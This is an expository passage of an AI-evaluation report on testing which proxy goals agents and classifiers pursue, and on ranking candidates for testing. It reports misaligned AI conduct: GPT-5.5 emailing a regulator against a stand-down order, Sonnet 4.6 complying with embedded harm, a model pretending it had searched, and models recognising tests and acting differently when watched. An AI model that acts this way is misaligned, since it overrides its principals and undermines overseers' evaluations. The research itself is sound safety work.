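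The situation must also resemble deployment. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. As a control, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its real rate. The model and the conversations were the same, so any large gap had to come from the replay environment, which appears to have caused most of the error.

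### Tests that a model recognises

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a particular problem for candidates such as seeking a high score or a reviewer's approval, because a model with one of these goals has reason to act like a model with the intended goal whenever it believes someone is checking. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises therefore can't separate the candidate from the intended goal.

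The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways to measure evaluation awareness. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions in its reasoning or answers that it is being tested. Prompted awareness is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the unprompted measure as a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the prompted measure as probably closer to an upper bound.

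Awareness can increase during training. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Williams and colleagues later compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in tests for scheming and tests for reward hacking with its behaviour in real conversations.

| Measure | In the tests | In real conversations |
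|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classified the transcript as a test | At least 98.9% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning stated that it was in an evaluation | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning dealt with how it was overseen | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the tests when asked, but it mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning in at most about a quarter of cases. A transcript with no mention of testing is therefore weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real. The model classified transcripts largely by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations did much better, with all three rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

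The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a language model called Beam. Beam's outputs mentioned testing about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). But the report counts only explicit mentions, which give a lower bound on how often Beam classified a situation as a test.

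The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that models probably do not yet perform many dangerous tasks in deployment, so a well-informed model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however lifelike the details. The most harmful candidates may therefore be the hardest to test realistically. Investigators can stage a milder version of the task that the model does perform in deployment, but they then have to argue that the model's behaviour would carry over to the dangerous one.

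### The price of a more convincing test

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the resources needed for extra realism using Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the environment for the model under test. In the more realistic version, the auditor drafts four possible actions at every turn. A copy of the model under test points out what looks artificial in each draft, the auditor revises it, and they repeat both steps once. The copy then compares the revised actions in pairs and chooses the most lifelike.

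To score realism, the researchers showed the model one test transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript half the time.

| Model under test | Cost of a plain test | Cost of a realistic test | Plain test's win rate | Realistic test's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $19.20 | 10% | 26% |
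| Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $33.80 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $28.00 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $23.90 | 14% | 23% |

The realistic tests cost 18 to 29 times as much as the plain ones and were still far from convincing. For Sonnet 4.6, running the 182 episodes from the earlier sample-size calculation would cost about $170 in the plain version and $3,500 in the realistic one, before grading. These figures exclude the extra charges caused by a flaw in the researchers' software. The researchers did not try to make the method cheaper, for example by refining only the most important turns.

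Making a test more realistic can also make it harder to control. As the auditor made its actions more lifelike, the tests drifted from the behaviour they were supposed to examine. For GPT-5.5, a score for keeping to the original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. A decorrelation test that drifts this way may no longer separate the candidate from the goal, so investigators have to recheck the separation after making it more realistic.

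Money spent on realism also can't be spent on a wider search. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer plain tests, with 235 turns instead of 30 and several attempts per scenario, the worst attempt showed more misbehaviour than the realistic test but was less realistic. They recommend the longer search for provoking as much misbehaviour as possible, and the realistic test when the main worry is that a model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

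### What a cheap test can settle

An easily built artificial test is enough to justify testing a candidate more realistically if the agent stays competent, the controls rule out accidents of layout or visibility, and the agent clearly follows the proxy at the expense of the goal. Such a result shows that the agent can detect the feature and will act on it in at least one situation.

An agent's behaviour in a plain test does not show that it would do the same in deployment. In some of the plain tests, GPT-5.5 found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no person to contact. It then took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. That combination never arose in the realistic tests, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the available channels. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of Google's Gemini agents by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, in which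 more realistic environments and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

Negative results from plain, low-effort tests are harder to interpret because they have many possible causes. The agent may have missed the feature or recognised the test, or the sample may have been too small. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that were stated openly in plain tests, but it went along with harm embedded in routine work in the realistic tests, often after its own reasoning had identified the problem. An investigator who had run only the plain tests would have overestimated its safety.

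Suppose a candidate has a 30% probability of being the agent's goal. A quick test comes back positive half the time if the candidate is the goal and 5% of the time if it isn't. A positive result raises the probability to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or 81%. A negative result lowers it only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.665), or 18%, which may still be high enough to justify a better test if an agent pursuing that goal could do serious harm. If a more realistic test detected the goal 90% of the time with the same false alarm rate, a negative result would lower the probability to about 4%.

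To rank candidates, investigators should record the resources needed for the least demanding test that passes all three checks, and separately those needed for any less demanding test that might move the candidate up. If the only test they have the resources to run fails a check, a negative result should leave the candidate's position unchanged, and they should note which check failed.

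## Cheap screens that shorten the list

Realistic decorrelation tests take too much work to run on every candidate, so investigators first apply screens, which are checks that take little work and remove or demote candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava describe such screening in detail for UNMASK, their method for text classifiers. They report how many candidates remained after each check. They then tested the remaining candidates directly by editing texts.

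Screening a pattern cost much less than testing it with edited texts. Proposing 625 patterns and checking their definitions cost $2.42 in language-model fees, or about 0.4 cents per pattern. Editing texts to test the final ten cost $7.12, or 71 cents per pattern.

### From 625 patterns to ten

The main experiment used natural language inference. A classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The intended goal is to compare the sentences' meanings. A candidate proxy is a surface pattern that often occurs with one label, as negation in the hypothesis does with contradiction.

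| Step | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o proposes patterns | 625 |
| Remove duplicate descriptions | 395 |
| Check and repair the code | 301 |
| Merge similar patterns that match the same examples | 172 |
| Test links with the labels, replicate them and rank | 10 |

Ravuru and Srivastava showed GPT-4o 5,000 training examples, with equal numbers of each label, in batches of 40 with the labels removed. GPT-4o proposed up to five patterns per batch, each with a description and a line of code to detect it. Code applies the same test every time, whereas a language model can misjudge whether a pattern is present. In a separate check, the best of three models, Qwen3-32B, matched the code's results in 93.9% of cases overall but in only 84.8% when a pattern combined several conditions.

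Removing patterns with identical code or nearly identical descriptions left 395. The researchers then ran each pattern on the examples that had inspired it, and Qwen3-32B judged whether the results matched the description. GPT-4o had two rounds to repair faulty code, and 301 patterns passed. To avoid merging patterns that only had similar descriptions, a second search for duplicates also required that their code be similar and that they match largely the same examples. This left 172 patterns.

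Testing 172 patterns against three labels means 516 tests. If no pattern had a real link with any label, about 26 tests would still come out positive at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits such errors. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the investigators will accept on average. It then keeps the first $k$ results. With 516 tests and $q$ at 5%, the limit is about 0.0001 in the first position and 0.0097 in the hundredth.

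The strongest of 516 links will tend to look stronger than they are in the data used to pick them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore ran the tests on 70% of the examples and repeated them on the remaining 30%. They kept a pattern only if its link was significant and its odds ratio was at least 1.5 in both parts. They dropped patterns that appeared in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, because these might be part of what the label means. They also dropped patterns that indicated their label less than 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They then grouped patterns that tended to occur together, kept the highest-scoring one from each group and took the top ten.

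The list did not depend heavily on GPT-4o. When the researchers replaced it with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, the new proposals included nine of the original ten patterns. Eight of the final ten matched, with Qwen3-32B used as the judge.

There is also some evidence that the filtering improved the list. In a second task, flagging toxic comments, the researchers used different lists to retrain a BERT classifier and measured its accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst. Accuracy was 71.8% with the screened list and 65.1% with patterns that a language model proposed without filtering. But the advantage depended on the retraining method. With another method, the screened list gave 66.0%, which was worse than the 69.3% from a simple list of single words.

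### The ranking score and its first choice

The score that decided the final ten gives equal weight to three quantities:

$$\text{score}=\frac13\left(\frac{\ln\mathrm{OR}-\ln\mathrm{OR}_{\min}}{\ln\mathrm{OR}_{\max}-\ln\mathrm{OR}_{\min}}+\text{coverage}+\text{precision}\right).$$

Coverage is the share of examples with the label that contain the pattern, and precision is the share of examples with the pattern that have the label. The fraction puts the odds ratio (OR) on a scale from 0 to 1. The published scores fit a scale running from the minimum OR of 1.5 to the highest value found, 10.01. For example, the pattern "more than two shared words" has an OR of 3.49, which becomes 0.44 on this scale. With coverage of 0.885 and precision of 0.39, the pattern scores 0.57.

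To check whether a classifier exploited a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o edit the pattern out of texts and measured how much the classifier's probability for the associated label changed. They counted the pattern as exploited only if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 1% level. The table gives the average change for BERT and the verdicts for both BERT and RoBERTa, a related model from 2019.

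| Rank | Pattern | Odds ratio | Coverage | Change (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |
| 2 | More than two shared words | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| 3 | Opposite absolutes in the two sentences | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| 4 | "Never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | Both |
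| 5 | "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| 6 | Word overlap above 50% | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Both |
| 7 | Shared words above 40% of all words used | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Both |
| 8 | Negation in the hypothesis | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
| 9 | Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| 10 | "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |

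The top-ranked pattern failed verification on both models. Its odds ratio came from only about six examples, five of them contradictions. These counts follow from the pattern's 1% coverage and 83% precision on the held-out part, which contained about 1,500 examples, about 500 of them contradictions. If one of the five contradictions with the pattern had carried another label, the link would no longer have been significant.

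The failure also rests on little data. The test used only 27 different texts. BERT's average change of −7.4 points was larger than the changes for the patterns ranked fifth and tenth, which the researchers verified with 78 and 75 texts. In the run with reported test statistics, the result was not significant (p = 0.113). If the change in that run equalled the average, its 95% interval ran from about −17 to +2 points, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than any in the table.

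Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test was underpowered, with a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, but they read the result as consistent with real non-reliance. Their 34% assumes a 5% significance level. At the 1% level they required, the chance was about 15%, and raising it to 80% would have taken about 120 texts. The pattern is therefore better recorded as undecided. RoBERTa's result for the fifth pattern is more convincing evidence of non-reliance because the average change across 78 texts was close to zero.

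The score was also a poor predictor of how strongly BERT relied on a pattern. Across the ten patterns, its rank correlation with the size of the change was 0.20, compared with −0.30 for the odds ratio, −0.56 for precision and 0.72 for coverage. Ten preselected patterns are too few to settle how to weight the score, but these figures are another reason to distrust rankings that favour rare features with high odds ratios.

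### Screening on existing counterexamples

Before editing any texts, Ravuru and Srivastava applied a screen that used the trained classifier. Some training examples contain a pattern but have a different label, such as a hypothesis with "not" that the premise implies. A classifier that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" unusually often for these examples. For a pattern $b$ associated with label $y_k$, the screen computes

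$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=y_k\mid b=1,\;y\ne y_k),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\hat y$ the classifier's answer. It compares this rate with the rate of the same answer in a control group without the pattern, and the pattern passes if the first rate is significantly higher at the 1% level.

Suppose a classifier answers "contradiction" for 60 of 400 examples that contain a negation but no contradiction (15%), and for 200 of 4,000 examples that contain neither (5%). The difference is about eight standard errors, so negation passes the screen. All the examples already exist, so no one has to write or edit any.

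All ten patterns passed the screen for both classifiers, but the edits then verified only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. In IMDB film reviews, eight patterns passed the screen and the edits verified none.

The counterexamples may be harder for other reasons. A hypothesis with "not" that doesn't contradict its premise may still come close to contradicting it, and a classifier that compares meanings could also make more mistakes on these examples. Large samples also make tiny differences statistically significant. With 4,000 counterexamples and 40,000 controls, a rise in error rate from 5% to 6% would pass the screen. Investigators can make the screen stricter by also requiring a minimum difference.

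The researchers edited texts only for patterns that had passed the screen, so the experiments do not show how often a pattern that a classifier exploits would fail it. Failing the screen is therefore a reason to test a candidate later, not to drop it.

### How far to trust the edits

Ravuru and Srivastava used sentiment classification to check that verification does not approve everything. The statistical screens selected words such as "terrible" and "superb", which correlate with the label because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. The researchers therefore expected no reliance on these words as shortcuts. They verified none of the five patterns they could test on SST-2, a set of short review texts, and none of the eight on IMDB, with average changes of only 0.26 and 0.67 points. These results come from one classifier with one random seed. Also, a long review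 usually contains other words with the same meaning, so removing one may change little even if the classifier relies on such words in general.

The edits must also preserve the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 did, including 45 of 50 for inference and 49 of 50 for toxic comments. The five failures for inference were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". Even so, such errors can look like reliance on the feature. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a classifier that uses both sentences correctly should lower its probability of contradiction. If 10% of the edits did this and each lowered the probability by 70 percentage points, the average would fall by 7 points, about as much as the smallest verified changes.

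When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together. One edit to a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal removed four patterns, and the change in probability counted towards all four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured change as an upper limit on what a single pattern contributes. This holds as long as the other patterns did not shift the prediction in the opposite direction. For toxic comments, they also tried removing one pattern while keeping the rest. Interjections then failed the test for BERT, although joint removal had lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 points. They did not run this stricter test for the inference task, so some of the nine patterns verified for BERT may have passed only because other patterns were removed with them.

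Verification also cannot show that a feature is only a proxy. The largest change for toxic comments, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what the classifier should detect, so people still have to decide whether a feature belongs to the intended goal.

### Looking for disagreement with a judge

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) made that decision part of the screen by using a second model as a judge. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, on 20 topics. For each topic, a language model compared several answers to the same prompt and proposed features that were more common in the higher-reward answers. Another model then rewrote answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible.

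A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version with the feature less than half the time. The judge stands in for the intended goal, so the rule selects features that raise the reward but make the answer worse by that goal. Ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 but made no difference to the judge's choices, so it did not count.

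Wang and colleagues repeatedly kept the candidates closest to the best available combinations of high reward and low judge approval, and had a language model propose variations on them. They found that the reward model often favoured answers about politics with three spaces between words, while the judge preferred such answers only about 2% of the time. The triple-spacing feature developed from "contains typographical errors", which lowered the reward. A screen that kept only features with a positive effect on reward would have discarded typographical errors in the first round, and the search might never have reached triple spacing.

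Averaging across prompt types could also have hidden the bias, because triple spacing raised the reward by 2.37 for questions about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails.

After further filtering, 17 candidates from seven topics remained. The researchers tested them on new prompts with rewrites from three different models and required significant results from at least two of the three. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. Long bullet points in brainstorming answers raised the reward by 6.37 with one rewriter but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the others, and this candidate failed. With the first rewriter alone, it would have looked like the strongest bias of the 17.

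To see what the proposal step might miss, Wang and colleagues gave a reward model artificial biases for cheerful openings such as "Sure", section headers and lists. A second copy, standing in for the judge, had its scores lowered for the same features, and they added random noise to both models' scores. The proposing model often named the right feature even when the noise far outweighed the bias, which they note suggests it was not simply reading the features off the scores. It did best when a feature appeared in some of the sampled answers but not in nearly all or nearly none. They ran only ten trials per setting, though, so a success rate of 50% would have a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. Proposing features for an agent would also depend on variation in the samples. A model that sees only levels where the coin is at the right can't learn how the agent responds to the coin's position.

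### Adding a feature and removing it

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from two answers to the same prompt with different rewards, and a feature that is clearly present in the higher-scoring answer but absent or much weaker in the other. It keeps the feature as a candidate explanation only if adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's reward and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's reward.

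Many plausible explanations fail when tested. For a reward model called FsfairX, only 35.6% of GPT-4o's proposals both raised the reward when added and lowered it when removed. After He and colleagues trained a smaller model on the results of such tests, 48.4% of its proposals met both conditions. Of GPT-4o's proposals that raised the reward when added, 22% did not lower it when removed, so testing only the addition would have let these through.

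Each of these checks uses a single pair of answers, so an irrelevant candidate can pass by chance. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a reward, about a quarter of irrelevant candidates would meet both conditions. Investigators should therefore require a candidate to pass the checks on several pairs.

### A counterexample screen for agents

Ravuru and Srivastava's counterexample screen has a natural equivalent for agents that act in an environment, though they did not test such agents. In Cheese on a Dish, where reaching the dish is the proxy for reaching the cheese, a training level that separates the dish from the cheese corresponds to a text that contains a pattern but lacks the label associated with it.

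The investigator begins by writing two short programs. The first checks that the cheese and the dish are in different places in a level and that the mouse can reach either without crossing the other. The second records which of the two the mouse reaches first in an episode. Suppose the cheese and the dish are apart in 40 of 20,000 training levels (0.2%). The investigator runs the finished agent once on each of those 40. Logs from training are a poor substitute because the agent was still changing.

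The mouse may cross the dish's square by accident on its way to the cheese, so the screen needs a control. For each of the 40 levels, the investigator finds an ordinary level and marks an empty square about as far from the mouse's start and from the cheese as the dish was. The control rate is how often the mouse crosses the marked square before reaching the cheese. The investigator should separately count episodes in which the mouse reaches neither target, because they may reflect lost ability.

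If the mouse reaches the dish first in 26 of the 40 levels and crosses the marked square in 8 of the 40 controls, the difference is about four standard errors and the dish moves up the list. If the figures are 12 and 8, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +29, which is too uncertain to move the dish up or down. The dish should move down only if there are enough levels to rule out a large difference.

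The screen cannot help when the proxy and the goal never conflicted in training, as in the original CoinRun experiment. If they conflicted in 0.1% of 100,000 training levels, those 100 levels would be enough for a useful comparison. The screen is therefore most helpful for candidates that were strongly but not perfectly correlated with the goal.

An agent that trained repeatedly on a fixed set of levels may have memorised what to do in the exceptions. It could ignore the dish in those 40 levels and still head for it in new ones. An investigator who has the level generator can avoid this problem by generating new levels with the same settings. A text classifier can also memorise exceptions, so a negative result on its own training examples has the same weakness.

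### Which text results may not apply to agents

Pass rates for agents may be very different from those for text classifiers. A classifier gives one answer per text, but an agent makes many decisions in an episode, and one early turn can determine which object it meets first. Unlike a classifier, an agent also collects much of its own training data.

Language models may propose worse candidates for an unfamiliar game. Researchers had documented the word-overlap and negation patterns in inference data by 2019, so GPT-4o may have read about them during training. Wang and colleagues did not tell the model proposing candidates that it was looking for biases, partly to keep it from repeating known ones. A new game has no such literature, so people who know the environment will probably need to add their own candidates.

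Two-way edits are also harder to make. The equivalent of the test in *RewardExplainer* would be to add a dish to a level without one and remove it from a level where it lay beside the cheese. Either edit could produce a level unlike any in training, which alone might make the agent behave oddly.

Features may be easier to define exactly for agents than for texts. A simulator records the position of every object, so a program can check whether the mouse reached the dish without interpreting language. But Ravuru and Srivastava point out that their method cannot find shortcuts that can't be expressed in code, such as a bias towards a certain style. For an agent, the equivalent might be a vague visual texture or a habit spread over hundreds of steps. Investigators should list such candidates separately, because being unable to code a feature is not evidence for or against the agent pursuing it.

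## Combining the criteria into an order of testing

The four criteria often rank the candidates that remain after screening in different orders. For example, a likely candidate may be nearly harmless, and the most harmful one may take the most resources to test. Investigators therefore need a rule for combining the criteria into one order. They could use pass-or-fail gates, a weighted sum, the risk priority number from engineering, or the expected value of the information from each test.

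An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A delivery robot earned reward in training for leaving parcels at the right address. The right house nearly always had a lit porch and a door mat, the nearest person was usually the customer, and every delivery ended with a "delivered" flag in the company's records. The investigators have 10 units to spend on tests. One unit is the cost of a day's work, and they measure harm in the same unit.

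| Candidate proxy | Probability that the robot pursues it ($p$) | Sensitivity of the test ($s$) | Harm averted by a repair ($H$) | Cost of the test ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit porch | 0.40 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Door mat | 0.30 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Nearest person | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20 | 4 |
| "Delivered" flag | 0.05 | 0.7 | 200 | 10 |

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the proxy if the robot is pursuing it. The flag has the largest harm because a robot pursuing it might set the flag without delivering anything. The robot might follow several of these features or none, so the four probabilities need not add up to 1, although here they do. If the robot follows each feature independently of the others, the chance that it follows none is about 30%.

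### Pass-or-fail gates

A gate is a minimum requirement. Investigators test candidate $i$ only if its value $x_{ik}$ on each criterion $k$ reaches a threshold $t_k$:

$$x_{ik}\ge t_k\quad\text{for every } k.$$

If the investigators require a probability of at least 10%, they exclude the flag and can test the other three features with 6 units. If they instead require a harm of at least 10, they exclude the porch and the mat. They can then test the nearest person, which takes fewer units than the flag, but the 6 units left are not enough to test the flag as well.

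Gates work well for yes-or-no facts, such as whether a feature ever reaches the network's inputs or whether its test would exceed the whole budget, but badly for matters of degree. A gate at 10% probability removes a candidate at 9.9%, however much harm it could do, and keeps a harmless one at 10.1%. Gates also don't rank the candidates that remain.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. The score is

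$$\text{score}_i=\sum_k w_k x_{ik},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. The criteria must first be on comparable scales, so suppose the investigators rate each from 1 to 5.

| Candidate proxy | Likelihood | Harm | Cheapness of test | Difficulty of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit porch | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Door mat | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Nearest person | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| "Delivered" flag | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

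On the likelihood scale, 1 means below 5%, 2 means 5% to 10%, 3 means 10% to 20%, 4 means 20% to 35%, and 5 means above 35%. The harm rating goes up at 3, 10, 30 and 100 units. The last column shows how easily ordinary monitoring would miss the problem, and is used only to calculate the risk priority number.

With equal weights on the first three ratings, the porch scores 12, the mat 11, the person 10 and the flag 8. If harm counts three times as much as the others, the flag comes first with 18, the porch and the person tie at 16, and the mat has 15.

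Equal weights can do surprisingly well, so the dependence on weights may be a less serious weakness than it looks. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an attempt to predict how a university's staff would later rate its graduate students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. With weights fitted to the data, the correlation was 0.38 on new students. For the admissions committee's judgement it was 0.19, although that comparison could include only 23 of the 111 students.

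Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining the information. In another study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a formula using the doctors' coded features did predict survival.

According to Dawes, fitted weights need about 15 to 20 past cases per predictor to beat equal weights. With four triage criteria, that is 60 to 80 candidates with known test results, so most investigators should start with equal weights. Equal weighting also requires that a higher value on a given criterion always count for a candidate or always count against it, whatever its other values are, and the triage criteria meet this condition.

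However, a sum is a poor approximation when each criterion scales the importance of the others. If the robot certainly does not pursue the flag, the harm of pursuing it is irrelevant, but a sum would still raise the flag's score for that harm. Ratings also shrink large differences. The flag's harm is 40 times the porch's, but its harm rating is only 2.5 times as high. UNMASK ranked patterns by an equally weighted sum, and its top-ranked pattern failed verification.

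### The risk priority number

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or process could fail and decide which to deal with first. They rate each possible failure for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detection ($D$), often from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number:

$$\mathrm{RPN}=S\times O\times D.$$

A high detection rating means existing checks would probably miss the failure. In the robot example, multiplying the 1-to-5 ratings for harm, likelihood and difficulty of noticing gives the flag a score of 5 × 2 × 4 = 40, the nearest person 24, the porch 20 and the mat 16. The investigators would test the flag first and spend the whole budget on it.

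The RPN leaves out the resources a test requires, which matter more to investigators choosing what to test than to engineers choosing what to fix. The detection rating $D$ can also cause confusion. A proxy that ordinary monitoring would miss deserves an early test, but the decorrelation test is worth less if it would probably miss the proxy. An investigator who gave a proxy a high $D$ because its test is insensitive would move it up the list, although the insensitivity is a reason to move it down.

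American and German carmakers replaced the RPN in their joint handbook in 2019 with a rating of how urgently each failure needs action.

### What goes wrong when ratings are multiplied

A rating from 1 to 5 is ordinal, meaning it records only order, like finishing places in a race. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that multiplication has no defined meaning for such ratings. Any other numbers in the same order would be equally valid. Suppose one candidate has a likelihood of 5 and a harm of 1, and another has a likelihood of 2 and a harm of 3. Their products are 5 and 6. If the scale is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, which is also a common choice, the products become 16 and 8, so the order reverses even though nobody's opinion of either candidate has changed.

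Krisper also repeats an example from Cox about risk matrices, which are tables that convert a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both kinds of spill arguably count as "frequent". The small spills then get a medium priority because each one is negligible, and the large spill gets a high priority. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

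Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, the matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

The negative correlation matters because converting quantities to ratings loses information about how much candidates differ. If one candidate is both likelier and more harmful than another, any sensible rule puts it first. If it is likelier but less harmful, the order depends on the sizes of those differences. For example, a candidate with a 36% probability and a harm of 31 has ratings of 5 and 4 on the robot's scales, with a product of 20. One with a 19% probability and a harm of 95 has ratings of 3 and 4, with a product of 12. The ratings put the first candidate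 ahead, although its expected harm is 11 and the second's is 18. Among the robot's four candidates, too, the likeliest ones do the least damage.

Small changes near a rating boundary can also have large effects on the ranking. If the investigators lowered the flag's probability from 5% to 4.9%, its likelihood rating would fall from 2 to 1 and its RPN from 40 to 20. The flag would drop from first place to a tie with the porch, although its expected harm would fall by only 2%.

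Multiplying ratings causes a further problem when the scale includes zero, because a single zero makes the product zero regardless of the other ratings. Investigators who multiplied 0-to-3 ratings for ease of representation and harm would therefore be using a gate without having decided to. If they want a gate, they should state it explicitly.

### What rough scores are good for

The objections apply more to the arithmetic than to scoring itself. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defends quantitative estimates partly because making them "forces you to be explicit about your assumptions". A colleague who disagrees with an order can then find which number they dispute. If one investigator ranks the flag first and another ranks it last, their ratings will show whether they disagree about how likely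 the flag is to be the agent's goal or how harmful that goal would be.

The same framework avoids the problem with multiplication by giving its scores a fixed meaning. Every two points stand for a factor of ten, so adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities:

$$\log(AB)=\log A+\log B.$$

80,000 Hours treats a difference of up to 3 points (a factor of about 32) between two problems as a close call. That margin is meant for much vaguer comparisons than those in the robot case, but investigators should still decide in advance how large a gap they will treat as meaningful.

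The most careful recent defence of the RPN is *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of checking treatment plans for proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy. Experts scored 44 possible failures, first with no checks and then with each kind of check. The total score fell by 40.3% with checks based on the treatment machine's log files, 34.7% with checks based on measurements and 8.5% with an independent dose calculation.

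Emert and colleagues accept the standard criticisms of the RPN, including that experienced raters' RPNs varied by an order of magnitude in one study. They defend it only as a rough stand-in for risk, used to compare patterns across a whole process scored with the same guide throughout. They rule out drawing conclusions from the rankings of single failures. Choosing which proxy to test first means ranking single items, so their defence does not cover it.

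### The value of a test

The fourth rule begins with the decision that the test is supposed to improve. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, describe how researchers in public health use this approach to choose studies. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from making a decision after seeing the data instead of now. If $d$ is a possible decision, $\theta$ the unknown facts, $x$ the data and $U$ the benefit,

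$$\mathrm{EVSI}=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_d \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(d,\theta)\mid x\bigr]\Bigr]-\max_d \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(d,\theta)\bigr].$$

Subtracting the cost of the study gives the expected net benefit of sampling.

For a candidate proxy, the decision is whether to repair the agent or leave it alone. Suppose the investigators would leave it alone without a test and repair it after a positive result. The agent pursues the proxy with probability $p$, the test detects this with probability $s$, and the repair then averts harm $H$. The test's net value is therefore

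$$V=psH-c.$$

The formula assumes that every detected proxy is repaired successfully. It also treats harms as additive, so repairing one proxy does not change the harm from another. $H$ should already exclude the resources a needed repair would use. A negative result has no value of its own here because it doesn't change what anyone does.

False alarms lower the value. If the test comes back positive with probability $f$ when the agent is not pursuing the proxy, and an unnecessary repair costs $R$, then

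$$V=psH-(1-p)fR-c.$$

For the flag, a false-alarm rate of 5% and an unnecessary repair costing 20 units would subtract 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.95.

Sometimes it is better to repair the agent without testing it first. Suppose an unnecessary repair for the lit porch loses only 2 units, because the investigators only have to add some dark porches to the training data. Repairing without a test has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. Testing first, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, has an expected value of 1.8 − 0.06 − 1 = 0.74. Testing first is slightly worse here, even though the porch is the most likely candidate. Investigators should make this comparison for any proxy that is likely and easy to repair.

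### Spending the robot's budget

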